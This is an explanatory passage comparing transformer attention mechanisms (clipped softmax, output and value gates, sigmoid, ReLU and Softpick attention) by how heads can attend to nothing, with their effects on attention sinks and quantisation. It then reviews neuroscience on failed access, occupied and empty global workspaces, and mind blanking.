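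"Choosing none" would be the better description if the null option had a nonzero learned value, because the head would then write a recognisable vector whenever no token matched, much as a broadcast sink does, and later layers could respond to it. If the value is zero, "abstaining" describes the effect on the residual stream more accurately, even though the null option still competes with the tokens and can win. Whether a global workspace could have a null winner of this kind depends on what the winner would broadcast.

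## Clipped, gated and unnormalised attention

A null option lets a head select nothing when the tokens' combined score is low. In other designs, whether a head selects nothing depends on how evenly the attention weight is spread, the residual stream at the query's position, the values, or each token's own score.

### Clipped softmax

Bondarenko and colleagues proposed clipped softmax in *Quantizable Transformers*. It takes the ordinary softmax weights, stretches them over a slightly wider range and cuts off whatever falls outside the range from 0 to 1:

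$$\tilde{a}_i = \text{clip}\big((\zeta-\gamma)\,a_i+\gamma,\ 0,\ 1\big)$$

The lower limit γ is zero or slightly negative, and the upper limit ζ is one or slightly more. With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, the new weight is 1.03 times the old one minus 0.03, or zero if that is negative. Any old weight below 0.03/1.03, about 0.029, becomes exactly zero.

If a head spreads its attention equally over 64 tokens, each has a softmax weight of 0.016. Clipped softmax sets all 64 weights to zero, so the head's output is also zero. With 20 tokens, it reduces each weight from 0.05 to 0.0215, and the weights sum to 0.43. Equal weights all become zero once there are 35 or more tokens.

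A head with clipped softmax therefore selects nothing when no candidate stands out, whether or not the candidates are relevant. The clipping acts on softmax weights, which don't depend on the overall level of the scores, so three tokens with equal scores keep a total weight of 0.94 whether they all score −10 or all score 5. Forty equally good matches get softmax weights of 0.025 each, and clipping sets them all to zero. A null option has the opposite weakness, because the combined weight of many poor matches can exceed its own. Clipping works best when one token is clearly ahead. A token with a score of 5 among 63 with scores of 0 keeps a weight of 0.69, and the others get exactly zero.

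In a left-to-right model, the first token of a text can't give zero weight to everything in this way, because its softmax weight on itself is always 1 and the formula leaves a weight of 1 unchanged.

The average weight over T tokens is 1/T, so a fixed cut-off is stricter in longer texts. Bondarenko and colleagues therefore tried setting γ to −α/T. With α = 4 and T = 128, the cut-off is about 0.030, nearly four times the average weight. In a six-layer version of BERT, values of α between 2 and 4 greatly reduced activation outliers for maximum text lengths from 32 to 256 tokens, with little harm to accuracy.

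Bondarenko and colleagues designed clipping to stop the feedback loop that they think causes these outliers. A clipped weight passes back no gradient, which should break the loop. Their results with BERT-base (109 million parameters) fit this account. They trained it on texts of at most 128 tokens, where equal attention gives each token a weight of 0.0078. With γ at −0.005, the cut-off is below that weight, and perplexity was 75 after compression to 8 bits per number. With γ at −0.01, the cut-off is above it, and perplexity was 7.1. At −0.015 it was 4.5, about the same as before compression. Raising the upper limit above 1, which lets weights reach exactly 1, made no clear difference.

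### Output gates

*Quantizable Transformers* also proposed a gate on each head's output. In the simplest version, each head has its own small set of weights that turn part of the layer's input at the query's position into a single number, and the gate is the sigmoid of that number. In BERT-base, these gates increase the model's size by less than 0.009 per cent.

The gate scales what the head retrieves, but its value doesn't depend on what was retrieved. In a hypothetical head that matches names to their earlier mentions, the gate can close at the word "the" because there is no name to look up. At the first mention of a name, the gate would normally open, and the softmax would distribute its full weight over tokens that don't match. To suppress the resulting output, the gate would have to depend on the scores or on the retrieved vector.

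This limit applies only within a layer. The gate can't use the result of its own head's search, but it can use information that earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, which may include whether the name has appeared.

A sigmoid gate is never exactly zero, but it can easily come close. An input of −10 reduces the head's output to about 0.005 per cent of its ungated value, however long the text is. An attention sink would need a score about 14.8 higher than those of 127 other tokens to reduce their combined weight to the same level, and about 21.5 higher if there were 100,000 of them.

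In tests on the six-layer BERT, gates that began almost fully open left the outliers in place, while gates that began almost closed made the model worse. Starting values from about 0.25 to 0.9 worked reasonably well.

### The compression results

Bondarenko and colleagues tested both methods on BERT-base, on a 125-million-parameter version of the language model OPT, and on a small vision transformer (ViT). They trained each network twice with different random seeds. The table shows the results before and after compression to 8 bits. Lower perplexity and higher accuracy are better.

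| Model and measure | Standard softmax | Clipped softmax | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, perplexity | 4.49 → 1,294 | 4.39 → 4.52 | 4.45 → 4.65 |
| OPT, perplexity | 15.96 → 39.46 | 16.29 → 37.22 | 15.55 → 16.02 |
| ViT, accuracy in per cent | 80.75 → 69.24 | 80.24 → 78.71 | 80.62 → 79.16 |
| ViT with an extra normalisation step, accuracy in per cent | 80.98 → 79.62 | 80.89 → 79.77 | 81.01 → 79.82 |

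Each row compares models that differ only in their attention. The paper's own summary is less strict, since it compares a standard vision transformer without the extra normalisation step to modified ones with it. In the vision transformer, clipping and gating help a great deal without that step but add little with it, because the step alone prevents nearly all the damage from compression.

Clipped softmax failed on OPT. The largest activations shrank somewhat, but the kurtosis rose from about 2,100 to 19,700. The researchers had no explanation. The failure may arise because OPT writes from left to right, so the number of tokens available to attend to depends on position, whereas BERT's tokens can all attend to the whole passage. With the setting in the table, equal attention is clipped to zero once a token can attend to at least 44 tokens, including itself, but a token near the start has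 almost no way to attend to nothing. The experiments did not test this explanation.

The gate's success on OPT suggests that exact zeros are not essential, because sigmoid gates never produce them. Gating also helped in larger models, but only partly. In a version of OPT with 1.3 billion parameters, compression raised perplexity from about 12 to 990 without gating and to 30 with it.

### Where to put the gate

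Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, tested gates at a much larger scale. Their main comparison used models with 15 billion parameters, about 2.5 billion of them active per token, trained on 400 billion tokens. They placed gates at five points in the attention layer and computed each gate's setting from the normalised residual stream at the position whose vector it scaled.

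| What the gate scales | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Nothing (standard model) | 6.026 |
| Each head's output | 5.761 |
| The values | 5.820 |
| The keys | 6.016 |
| The queries | 5.981 |
| The layer's combined output | 6.017 |

Gates on queries or keys can't turn a head off, because shrinking the queries or keys only makes the attention weights more even. A gate on the combined output can reduce the whole layer's contribution but can't turn off one head while keeping another. The two remaining positions, the head's output and the values, worked best.

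The output gate in the table has a separate factor for every number in the output, which adds 201 million parameters. The extra parameters don't explain the improvement, because 16 extra query heads per layer add just as many and reached only 5.953. A gate with a single factor per head adds 1.6 million parameters and reached 5.792.

Qiu and colleagues also measured how much attention went to the first token, averaged over all layers, and how open the gates were.

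| Gate | Average gate value | Weight on the first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 46.7 per cent | 6.026 |
| Output, one factor per number | 0.116 | 4.8 per cent | 5.761 |
| Output, one factor per head | 0.172 | 7.3 per cent | 5.792 |
| Output, same factors for all heads | 0.271 | 30.1 per cent | 5.801 |
| Values | 0.221 | 29.7 per cent | 5.820 |
| Output, fixed after training | 0.335 | 36.4 per cent | 5.917 |
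| Output, limited to between 0.5 and 1 | 0.653 | 45.1 per cent | 5.900 |

The sink nearly disappeared only when each head could close its own gate for a particular query, as the no-op account predicts. In one of the last two variants, the gate couldn't fall below 0.5, so it couldn't switch a head off, and the sink remained almost as strong as before. In the other, the gate had a fixed value, so it couldn't open for one query and close for another, and much of the sink remained.

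The improvement in perplexity has other causes too. The gate limited to between 0.5 and 1 achieved almost half the full improvement. Normalising each head's output, without any gate, reduced perplexity to 5.847, about two-thirds of the improvement. Qiu and colleagues explain that a value normally passes through two matrices in a row, which amount to a single matrix of limited rank unless there is a nonlinear step between them. A gate or normalisation provides that step. Lower perplexity is therefore weak evidence that heads needed a way to select nothing.

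They also applied SiLU, a function that multiplies each number by its own sigmoid, to the head's output. This is a simple gate that does depend on what the head retrieved. It reduced perplexity only to 5.975, but it has no learned weights, so the result is weak evidence of how well a trained gate of this kind would work.

Smaller models, with 1.7 billion parameters and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, improved less. Perplexity fell from 6.180 to 6.130, with the feed-forward layers narrowed to keep the two models the same size. Gating also made training more stable. At a high learning rate, one ungated model failed to train, while its gated counterpart reached a perplexity of 7.08.

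The gated models performed better on texts longer than those they were trained on. After Qiu and colleagues extended the models' range to 128,000 tokens, the gated model scored 58.8 on RULER, a long-text benchmark, and the ungated one scored 31.7. Before the extension, at 32,000 tokens, their scores were almost the same (79.8 and 79.5), so the sink did little harm at lengths the models had trained on. The researchers suggest that the extension method disturbs the attention scores that a sink depends on, but they don't explain this rigorously.

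Alibaba's Qwen team, which ran these experiments, later used output gates in its released models. The survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* lists Qwen3-Next and Qwen3.5, and Fu and colleagues add Qwen3.6. Fu and colleagues found that many heads' gates in Qwen3-Next were nearly closed on average, while a few were wide open. They found a similar imbalance in Llama 3.1 and gpt-oss when they treated the weight not given to the sink as a gate. They regard this imbalance as wasted capacity. But a head whose gate is nearly closed on average may still matter for some tokens, and a low gate value can still pass a substantial output if the vector it scales is long.

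### Gates that depend on the values

Bu, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Value-State Gated Attention for Mitigating Extreme-Token Phenomena in Transformers*, proposed a gate that depends on what each attended token has to offer. For token j with value $v_j$, a learned vector w gives the gate $g_j$, and the head's output for query i becomes

$$o_i = \sum_j g_j\,a_{ij}\,v_j, \qquad g_j = \sigma(v_j \cdot w)$$

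This comes closer to rejecting retrieved content than an output gate does, because the content itself sets the gate. But the gate's setting is the same for every query. If a token's gate is closed, no query can get much from that token through this head, and if it is open, every query that gives the token weight receives its value. To retrieve nothing for one query and something for the next, the head must still move its weight to a token with a closed gate, which then works as a sink. This may be why Qiu and colleagues' value gate left 29.7 per cent of the weight on the first token, though it reduced the largest activations from 1,053 to 125. Qiu and colleagues computed the gate from the attended token's residual stream, so their result doesn't directly test the design of Bu and colleagues, who report that their own gate weakens sinks.

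Bu and colleagues intend their gate to break the mutual reinforcement that shrinks a sink's value. In standard attention, the gradient that reaches a token's value is proportional to the weight on that token. With their gate, the gradient has two parts, one multiplied by $g_j$ and one by $g_j(1-g_j)$. Both go to zero as the gate closes, so the value no longer has to shrink.

But the same is true of a gate that depends on the attended token's residual stream, the design they compare theirs with. In their formula for that design, the gradient is also multiplied by $g_j$, so it also disappears when the gate closes. The two designs differ only while the gate is at least partly open. The value gate can't make finer distinctions either, because the value is the token's normalised residual stream multiplied by a matrix, so a gate with direct access to that stream can reproduce any setting of the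 value gate. Any advantage the value gate has must therefore come from how training proceeds.

Bu and colleagues also attribute the comparison design to Bondarenko and colleagues and to Qiu and colleagues. But the gate in *Quantizable Transformers* and the one that worked best for Qiu and colleagues depend on the query token rather than the attended token. They can therefore suppress a head's output for a single query, which a value gate alone can't do.

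### Sigmoid and ReLU attention

Sigmoid attention applies a sigmoid to each score and uses the result as the weight, without dividing by the sum of the weights. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.5. If all three scores are −10, each weight is about 0.00005, so the head adds almost nothing. ReLU attention, which Ran-Milo used to solve the trigger task without a sink, can give every token a weight of exactly zero.

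Both functions compute each token's weight from that token's score alone, so they can select one token, several or none. The drawback is that raising one token's score no longer lowers the weights of the others. In the earlier softmax example, raising token C's score from 0 to 2 cut token A's weight from 0.665 to 0.422. Under sigmoid attention, A's weight stays at 0.88 regardless of C's score. If two strong matches have conflicting values, both contribute at full strength, and later layers have to handle the conflict.

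The total weight in sigmoid attention also has no fixed limit. A thousand tokens with scores of −3 each get a weight of 0.047, which adds up to about 47. Softmax-plus-one also gives such tokens some weight, but it caps their total at one. To keep the total for a thousand tokens at 0.05, sigmoid attention would need scores of about −9.9. Dividing the weights by the number of tokens limits the total but shrinks the weight of a good match in a long text, even if no other token is relevant.

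*Attention Sink in Transformers* describes SWAT, a model that combines sigmoid attention with a sliding window, and claims that independent weights make sinks impossible. That claim is too strong, because a token whose key matches nearly every query would still get a weight near one from each of them. Sigmoid attention only removes the need for a sink, since the weights don't have to sum to one. The evidence supports this weaker claim. *Softpick* (Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji, 2025) reports that Gu and colleagues found sinks became weaker without normalisation and returned with it.

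### Softpick

Zuhri and colleagues wanted to let a head reject every token without giving up competition. Their function, Softpick, gives token i the weight

$$a_i = \frac{\max(e^{s_i}-1,\ 0)}{\sum_j |e^{s_j}-1|}$$

Since the exponential of 0 is 1, a token needs a score above 0 to get any weight. If no score is above 0, all the weights are exactly zero. In practice, the denominator includes a tiny constant to prevent division by zero when every score is exactly 0.

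With softpick, scores of 2, 1 and 0 give weights of 0.79, 0.21 and 0, which total one. If the last score falls to −10, the weights become 0.70, 0.19 and 0, which total 0.89, because the last token adds to the denominator but not to the output. The first token in a text gives itself a weight of almost exactly one if its score is clearly positive and zero if it is negative. Softpick therefore allows the first token to attend to nothing, which clipped softmax does not.

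Zuhri and colleagues kept rejected tokens in the denominator to help training. If a negative score affects neither the numerator nor the denominator, it receives no gradient, and a head that rejects everything may never recover. Because the denominator uses absolute values, a rejected token's score still receives a gradient as long as some other token passes. If every token fails, small changes to the scores leave all the weights at zero, so the query provides no gradient through its weights and the head has to learn from other queries.

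In long texts, this choice can shrink the weight of a good match, because each irrelevant token with a score far below zero still adds almost 1 to the denominator. The table applies each rule to three cases. ReLU attention there divides each positive score by the number of tokens, and clipped softmax uses limits of −0.03 and 1.

| Rule | Total weight on three tokens scoring −10 | Total weight on 1,000 tokens scoring −3 | Weight on one token scoring 3 among 1,000 scoring −3 |
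|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 | 1 | 0.29 |
| Softmax-plus-one | 0.0001 | 0.98 | 0.28 |
| Clipped softmax | 0.94 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Sigmoid | 0.0001 | 47 | 0.95 |
| ReLU | 0 | 0 | 0.003 |
| Softpick | 0 | 0 | 0.02 |

Softpick and ReLU attention are the only rules here that reject both groups of poor matches. But in the last case, Softpick leaves the good token with only 2 per cent of the weight. The poor tokens add nothing to the output themselves, but they shrink it by enlarging the denominator. A head can avoid this by giving irrelevant tokens scores just below zero, where they add very little to the denominator, or by giving the good token a much higher score (about 6.9 would give it half the weight).

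Zuhri and colleagues suspect that this effect, which they call underscoring, explains some of their results. They trained a softmax model and a Softpick model at each of two sizes. With 340 million parameters, the final training losses differed by 0.004. With 1.8 billion, Softpick's loss was 0.12 higher, and it scored 43.5 per cent on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, compared with 49.4 per cent for softmax. Softpick was also not consistently better at finding a key hidden in a long text, though one might have expected cleaner weights to help.

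The other possible cause they suggest is heads that almost never switch on. They call a head dead if its output is nearly zero for at least 95 per cent of tokens. By the end of training, 9 per cent of heads in the smaller model and 21 per cent in the larger one were dead. Removing these heads raised the smaller model's perplexity from 26.5 to 65.4, so at least some of them were essential at the few tokens where they were active. In the larger model, perplexity rose only from 20.9 to 21.5. Many of its dead heads may be wasted, which would fit its weaker results.

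### Comparing the sink rates

Zuhri and colleagues also compared Softpick with other methods in short training runs of 10,000 steps, using models with 340 million parameters. For each head, they averaged the weight that all queries gave the first token. The sink rate is the percentage of heads for which this average exceeds a threshold, here 0.2 or 0.3. It does not measure the share of attention that the first token receives. The last column gives the percentage of all attention weights that were exactly zero.

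| Method | Heads above 0.2 | Heads above 0.3 | Zero weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 48.0 | 34.9 | 0.2 |
| Softmax without negative scores | 33.1 | 25.6 | 60.7 |
| Softmax-plus-one | 24.4 | 16.4 | 0.1 |
| Learned null score, as in gpt-oss | 19.3 | 8.8 | 0.1 |
| Output gate | 5.0 | 2.0 | 0.7 |
| Softpick | 0.02 | 0.00 | 92.7 |

(Standard softmax has a few zeros because computers round extremely small weights down.)

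The measure favours methods whose weights can total less than one. If a head's Softpick weights add up to 0.15 on average, the head can't count as having a sink even if the first token receives all of that weight. The null options benefit in the same way, but less. The output gate doesn't benefit, because the softmax weights still sum to one, so comparing its 5 per cent with Softpick's 0.02 understates how well it does. A fairer measure would be the first token's share of the weight that a head gives to real tokens.

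The most surprising case is the version of softmax that discards negative scores. A third of the heads still had a sink, even though a head can reject every token by giving them all negative scores. This may be because a head's weights total either zero or one, so a head that needs to add only a small amount must still put the rest of its weight somewhere, such as on a sink. This explanation fits the view that sinks scale a head's output by degrees as well as switching it off. Negative scores also get no gradient, which could make it hard for training to use the off state well.

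The runs were too short to test the models' abilities usefully, and sinks were still developing. In the full training run of the same-sized standard model, the share of heads above 0.3 reached 63 per cent. The ranking of the methods could change with longer training.

### What makes each method decline

The table below compares the methods by what causes a head to select nothing. It excludes cases where the output is zero because the values cancel or are themselves zero, and cases where a computer rounds tiny numbers to zero.

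| Method | What makes a head decline | Exact zero possible? | Do tokens still compete? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Null option | The combined score of all the tokens is low | No | Yes, with each other and with the null option |
| Clipped softmax | No token's share of the weight exceeds the cut-off | Yes, except at the first token of a left-to-right model | Yes |
| Output gate | The residual stream at the query's position closes the gate | No | Yes, before the gate scales the result |
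| Value gate | The weight falls on tokens whose values close their gates | No | Yes, but the gates act separately on each token |
| Sigmoid attention | Every token's score is very low | No | No |
| ReLU attention | No token's score is above zero | Yes | No |
| Softpick | No token's score is above zero | Yes | Yes, and rejected tokens also reduce the weights of those that pass |

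## Failed access and the empty workspace in human cognition

A person may fail to notice a buzzing phone because the buzz is too faint to register, because they are absorbed in a novel and have only the story in mind, or because they are in dreamless sleep and have nothing in mind. In each case one could say that no content wins the competition for the global workspace, but the state of the workspace is different.

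Failed access means that a particular content, here the buzz, does not enter the workspace, whatever else is in it. This happens in all three cases. In an occupied workspace, the existing content stays and nothing new enters, as with the novel. An empty workspace has no content, as in dreamless sleep. An experiment that shows only that a stimulus failed to gain access does not show whether the workspace was occupied or empty.

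### The same vowel, heard or missed

In *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing*, Sergent, Corazzol and colleagues (2021) tested whether access is all-or-none. They recorded brain activity with scalp electrodes (EEG) while 20 people listened to French vowels in continuous noise, varying the vowels' strength around the point where listeners begin to hear them. In an active session, the listeners identified each vowel and rated its audibility on a continuous scale. In a passive session, they heard the same sounds while doing unrelated tasks.

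If access is all-or-none, a vowel near the threshold should produce a full response on some trials and none on others. Responses should therefore vary most near the threshold. Suppose a heard vowel produces a response of 10 and a missed one a response of 0. If the listener hears half the vowels, the average and standard deviation are both 5. If the listener hears nine in ten, the average rises to 9 and the standard deviation falls to 3. A graded response could have the same averages, but we wouldn't expect its variability to peak near the threshold.

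Every listener's audibility ratings showed this peak. Near the threshold, the ratings fell into two clusters, one around 0 per cent and the other above 50 per cent. For the first 250 milliseconds after a vowel began, a graded model fitted the EEG best. From about 250 to 700 milliseconds, the all-or-none model fitted better, with a probability above 95 per cent for most of that period. As the all-or-none model predicts, the response to a missed vowel did not grow with the vowel's strength.

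The researchers could then predict from the EEG which vowels a listener would report hearing, using a model they had fitted without the listener's answers. When one heard vowel was compared with one missed vowel, the model gave the heard vowel the higher score more than three-quarters of the time.

Having to answer might itself create an all-or-none response, since an answer is a decision. The passive session addressed this problem by giving listeners no task on the sounds. Areas involved in planning movements no longer responded, but late activity in other areas continued and still showed the peak in variability. The vowel had to be stronger to reach the peak, probably because the listeners were not attending to the sounds.

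Sergent and colleagues also interrupted the passive session at random to ask listeners what was on their minds. The sound accounted for 19 per cent of the answers. Most of the other answers were about the unrelated tasks or the listener's own thoughts, and listeners very rarely reported having nothing in mind or falling asleep. So when a vowel failed to gain access in this session, something else usually occupied the workspace. But the unrelated tasks kept the listeners busy, so reports of having nothing in mind may be less rare in idle moments.

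### Subliminal and preconscious stimuli

In 2006, Dehaene and colleagues proposed a taxonomy that separates two causes of failed access. A subliminal stimulus is too weak to cause ignition, the self-amplifying response that marks access, even if the person attends to it. A preconscious stimulus is strong enough, but the person is attending to something else, and it could still become conscious if they attended to it in time.

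Gaillard and colleagues studied subliminal processing by briefly flashing words to ten patients with electrodes inside the brain. A visual mask kept the patients from consciously seeing some of the words. The masked words still produced activity in several cortical areas, but mostly within the first 300 milliseconds and without coordinated activity between distant areas.

Inattentional blindness, as in the gorilla experiment, provides examples of preconscious processing. *Isolating neural correlates of conscious perception* (Pitts, Metzler and Hillyard, 2014) describes experiments in which a distracting task kept people from noticing shapes made of short lines. Their visual areas still responded to the shapes from about 160 to 220 milliseconds. When people did notice the shapes, a further response followed from about 200 to 300 milliseconds.

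The taxonomy classifies stimuli, not states of the workspace, so it has no category for an empty workspace. A subliminal stimulus would fail to enter the workspace even if it were empty. A preconscious stimulus usually fails to enter because the person is attending to something else, which suggests that the workspace is occupied.

Vowels at the threshold are harder to classify, because listeners in the active session were attending and the same vowel sometimes gained access. The brain's state just before a stimulus may decide the outcome. *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception* reports that brain activity before a visual stimulus influences whether the stimulus gains access. Small variations in this activity make little difference, but large ones can lead to unconscious processing.

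### A workspace occupied by spontaneous activity

Dehaene and Changeux (2005), in *Ongoing Spontaneous Activity Controls Access to Consciousness*, built a simulation that shows how earlier activity could have this effect. It has four levels of brain areas, from a sensory level up to a high-level association area, with two competing representations at each level. A stimulus sends a wave of activity upwards. If it lasts long enough, the higher levels send activity back down, creating a loop that sustains itself for 200 to 300 milliseconds, which is ignition in the model. While one representation is active, it inhibits the other.

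The loop stops because active neurons gradually become harder to excite. When the researchers removed this adaptation, the activity continued indefinitely. Adaptation therefore limits how long one content can keep others out.

They presented the same 15-millisecond stimulus 100 times, with the neurons in a different state each time. The upward wave appeared in most runs, but the later activity fell into two clusters, either strong or absent, much like the responses that Sergent and colleagues later recorded in listeners. The probability of ignition depended on the phase of the network's ongoing oscillations when the stimulus arrived.

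Ignition can also begin without a stimulus. It then usually starts at the highest level and spreads downwards, a pattern Dehaene and Changeux compare to a spontaneous thought. To see how this affects perception, they found a moment when representation 1 ignited on its own, then reran that stretch of the simulation with a stimulus for representation 2 added at different times. During the spontaneous ignition, the stimulus produced only a short upward wave. A stimulus presented before or after it ignited representation 2 normally, and if the stimulus came just before, the spontaneous ignition didn't occur.

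This is an occupied workspace, and it could explain inattentional blindness. In the model, a passing thought is enough to cause blocking, even without an instruction to concentrate on something else.

The simulation also has states in which nothing ignites. These states depend on a current that represents arousal signals from deep in the brain. A more negative current means higher arousal.

| Arousal current (μA/cm²) | Activity without a stimulus | Shortest stimulus that causes ignition |
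|---|---|---|
| Closer to zero than about −0.6 | No ignition | None, however long or strong |
| −0.6 | No firing or fast oscillations | Just over 30 milliseconds |
| −0.8 | Ignition is rare | 15 milliseconds |
| −1.0 | Low firing rates and oscillations, with rare ignition | 5 milliseconds |
| Beyond −1.2 | A steady stream of ignitions | Depends on whether an ignition is under way |

At middle levels of arousal, the workspace in this model is often empty, but a suitable stimulus can ignite at any moment. At the lowest levels, the workspace is empty because nothing can ignite. At the highest levels, it is nearly always occupied. The model shows that a workspace with an ignition threshold can be empty during wakefulness, although the exact numbers depend on settings the researchers chose, and a model with two possible contents is far simpler than a brain.

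### The search for a second ignition

An ignition in the 2005 model lasts less than a third of a second, yet a person can look at a picture for much longer. A later version of the theory explains this with two ignitions. The first brings the picture into the workspace, where it remains in a form that is barely detectable in neural activity. When the picture disappears, a second ignition replaces it with whatever the person sees next. On this account, a workspace can be occupied even when no ignition is happening.

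The Cogitate consortium tested this prediction in a project that compared the neuronal workspace theory with a rival, integrated information theory. Supporters of both theories agreed in advance on the predictions and on what would count as failure. Dehaene co-wrote the plan, *An adversarial collaboration protocol for testing contrasting predictions* (Melloni, Mudrik and colleagues, 2023).

*Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 256 people who looked at faces, objects, letters and letter-like shapes while watching for a few specified targets. Each picture appeared for 0.5, 1.0 or 1.5 seconds, followed by a blank screen with a fixation mark. All the pictures were easy to see, so the experiment tested how content stays in consciousness and leaves it, not why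 a stimulus fails to enter it.

The theory predicted a burst of prefrontal activity 0.3 to 0.5 seconds after a picture appeared and another after it disappeared. The most direct evidence came from 31 patients with electrodes inside the brain. Of 655 prefrontal electrodes, 123 responded when a picture appeared, but none showed the predicted pair of responses. The same analysis found the pattern at 10 electrodes elsewhere, mainly in visual areas, so the method could detect it. A less restrictive search found one prefrontal electrode that responded to both events, but about 0.15 seconds after each, earlier than predicted.

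Prefrontal activity also distinguished faces from objects when the pictures appeared but not when they disappeared, even when the pictures were relevant to the task. Recordings from outside the head gave some hints of paired responses, but these depended on the analysis settings and may have come from other areas. Ferrante and colleagues consider the missing second ignition the most substantial challenge to the workspace theory in their results. They argue that the workspace should have registered the clear change from the picture to the blank screen.

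The result doesn't show that the workspace was empty after a picture disappeared. Even the theory predicted that the blank screen would become the new content. The result also doesn't show that the old picture stayed in the workspace, since the participants could see that it had gone.

The theory's supporters, who published their own interpretation alongside the results, could reply that the participants may not have noticed each disappearance. Participants only had to identify targets, so their attention could move on once they had recognised that a picture was not a target. The disappearance would then be a preconscious event, and the missing ignition would be a case of failed access. But the supporters would need evidence for this, such as results from a version of the experiment in which people report when each picture disappears. They would also have to explain when the picture left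 the workspace, and why no ignition marked the arrival of the next content.

Ferrante and colleagues note that theorists can also revise the proposed brain mechanism and keep the more abstract idea of a workspace. The missing ignition counts most strongly against the claim that prefrontal ignition marks every change of content. It is weaker evidence against a threshold for entry, because the pictures produced strong prefrontal responses when they appeared.

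### Routine tasks, sleep and anaesthesia

A workspace might also be inactive because a task has become routine. In an earlier model from 1998, Dehaene, Changeux and Michel Kerszberg simulated the Stroop task, in which people respond to a colour word or to the colour of its ink while the other interferes. *Apophatic science* describes how the network learned the task after a period of errors and effort that resembled human performance. Workspace activity in this model is high while the task is new or difficult and falls as it becomes routine. *An Integrative Model of Effortful Control* likewise predicts that workspace activity should rise with the demands of a task.

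Lower activity in a routine task does not imply that a person's workspace is empty. The simulated network processes only the task, so its workspace has little to do when specialised processors can do the work alone. A person can use the free capacity for other thoughts. Ward and Wegner (2013) point out in *Mind-blanking* that people walk, drive and pretend to listen while attending to something else.

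Dreamless sleep and anaesthesia are clearer examples of an empty workspace. Dehaene and Changeux cite brain-imaging studies in which metabolism during sleep, anaesthesia and coma falls most in prefrontal, parietal and cingulate areas, where they expect many workspace neurons. Sounds still activate a sleeping person's thalamus and auditory cortex but don't produce the wider response seen in waking people. This resembles the lowest arousal level in the simulation, at which even strong stimuli can't trigger ignition.

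Sleep alone does not prove emptiness, however. Munoz-Musat, Le Coz and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral, experiential, and physiological signatures of mind blanking*, note that people often report dreams when woken from non-REM sleep, and that other researchers have found brief signs of conscious processing even in its deepest stage. A sleeper who reports nothing may also have had an experience and forgotten it.

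Sleep and anaesthesia also provide little evidence about whether a working competition can end without a winner. If nothing can ignite, every content fails to enter the workspace because the workspace is shut down. A better test would be a person who is awake and able to respond but has nothing in mind.

### Reports of a blank mind

Ward and Wegner describe mind blanking as attention that is nowhere, whereas in mind wandering it is somewhere else. They say blanking is difficult to study because people can't easily imagine a blank mind in advance or remember one afterwards, and trying to examine it ends it.

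Munoz-Musat and colleagues recorded the brain activity of 62 people during a monotonous task. Participants watched a rapid series of digits or faces on a screen and pressed a button for each one except the digit 3 or a smiling face. Every 40 to 70 seconds, the experimenters interrupted them to ask about their mental state just before the interruption. About half the answers were "on task", about a third were "off task" and 16 per cent counted as blank. Other studies have found blanking in 14 to 18 per cent of answers during focused tasks and about 6 per cent at rest.

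Blanking differed from mind wandering. In the five seconds before reporting a blank mind, participants responded more slowly and missed more of the digits and faces that required a press, though still fewer than 20 per cent of them. When people were on task, each digit or face produced a clear late brain response at about 400 to 650 milliseconds, which many researchers associate with conscious access. This response was weaker and later during mind wandering, and there was no clear response during blanking. A classifier trained on the EEG could distinguish whether the participant was looking at a face or a digit during on-task and mind-wandering periods, but not during blanking.

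These measurements are good evidence that the digits and faces failed to gain access during blanking. They don't show that the workspace was empty, because a thought could have occupied it. The comparison with mind wandering is weak evidence that it was empty, since during mind wandering the participants had thoughts unrelated to the task and still showed some late response to the pictures. But stronger absorption in a thought could weaken that response further. The classifier also failed at about 200 milliseconds, before ignition should begin, so part of the cause may be weak sensory processing rather than the competition for access.

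A blank report may mean that the person had no conscious content. Munoz-Musat and colleagues favour this interpretation and suggest that blanking could be a gap between two ignitions. Their strongest evidence is that one measure of information shared across the brain fell during blanking, especially between frontal and parietal areas, much as it does in unconscious states. This seems to contradict a 2022 study by Mortaheb and colleagues, which found unusually high connectivity across the whole brain during blanking. But Munoz-Musat and colleagues also found a rise in a second measure, which detects whether areas oscillate together. Activity in distant areas can rise and fall together without the areas exchanging much information, as happens during the slow waves of sleep, so high connectivity is not necessarily a sign of broadcast.

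Another interpretation is that there was some content, but the person forgot it or failed to notice it. The experiment can't exclude this, because a thought that never reached memory would lead to the same report as no thought at all. The researchers made the problem worse by counting "don't remember" answers as blank. These were only 2.6 per cent of all answers, but about one in six of those in the blank category.

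A third possibility is that the person was aware of blankness itself. "Nothing is on my mind" would then be a content, just as silence can be something one notices, and the workspace would be occupied. If such a content is broadcast like any other, there should be signs of widespread information sharing, and the fall in that measure counts against this possibility. But the researchers averaged over several seconds, so they could have missed a brief awareness of blankness just before or during the question. We can't settle this from the report alone, because a person has to form the thought "my mind was blank" to report it.

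On balance, the evidence makes moments without content plausible but doesn't establish them. Blanking becomes more common after sleep deprivation, and earlier work linked it to sleep-like slow waves in awake people. If the workspace is sometimes empty during blanking, it may be partly shut down rather than fully working and ready for content.

### What the theory's authors accept

Failed access is central to the neuronal workspace theory, since without it there would be no threshold. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory, are equally committed to the idea that the workspace can already be occupied. Their commentary on research into a language model, *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026), states that entry should be all-or-nothing and should depend on whether the workspace is "available or already engaged". It explains inattentional blindness by the workspace's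 limited capacity.

Whether they are committed to an empty workspace depends on the state of the brain. At very low arousal, the 2005 model allows no ignition, so on that model the workspace has to be empty. For people who are awake, their position is less definite. In a passage that *Apophatic science* quotes, Dehaene calls conscious "whichever representation, at a given time, wins the competition". This defines a winner but does not establish that there always is one. The word "available" suggests that sometimes nothing wins, because an available workspace need not always be engaged, and the 2005 model includes quiet periods between ignitions. Naccache also co-wrote the blanking study, which argues for gaps in the conscious content of people who are awake.

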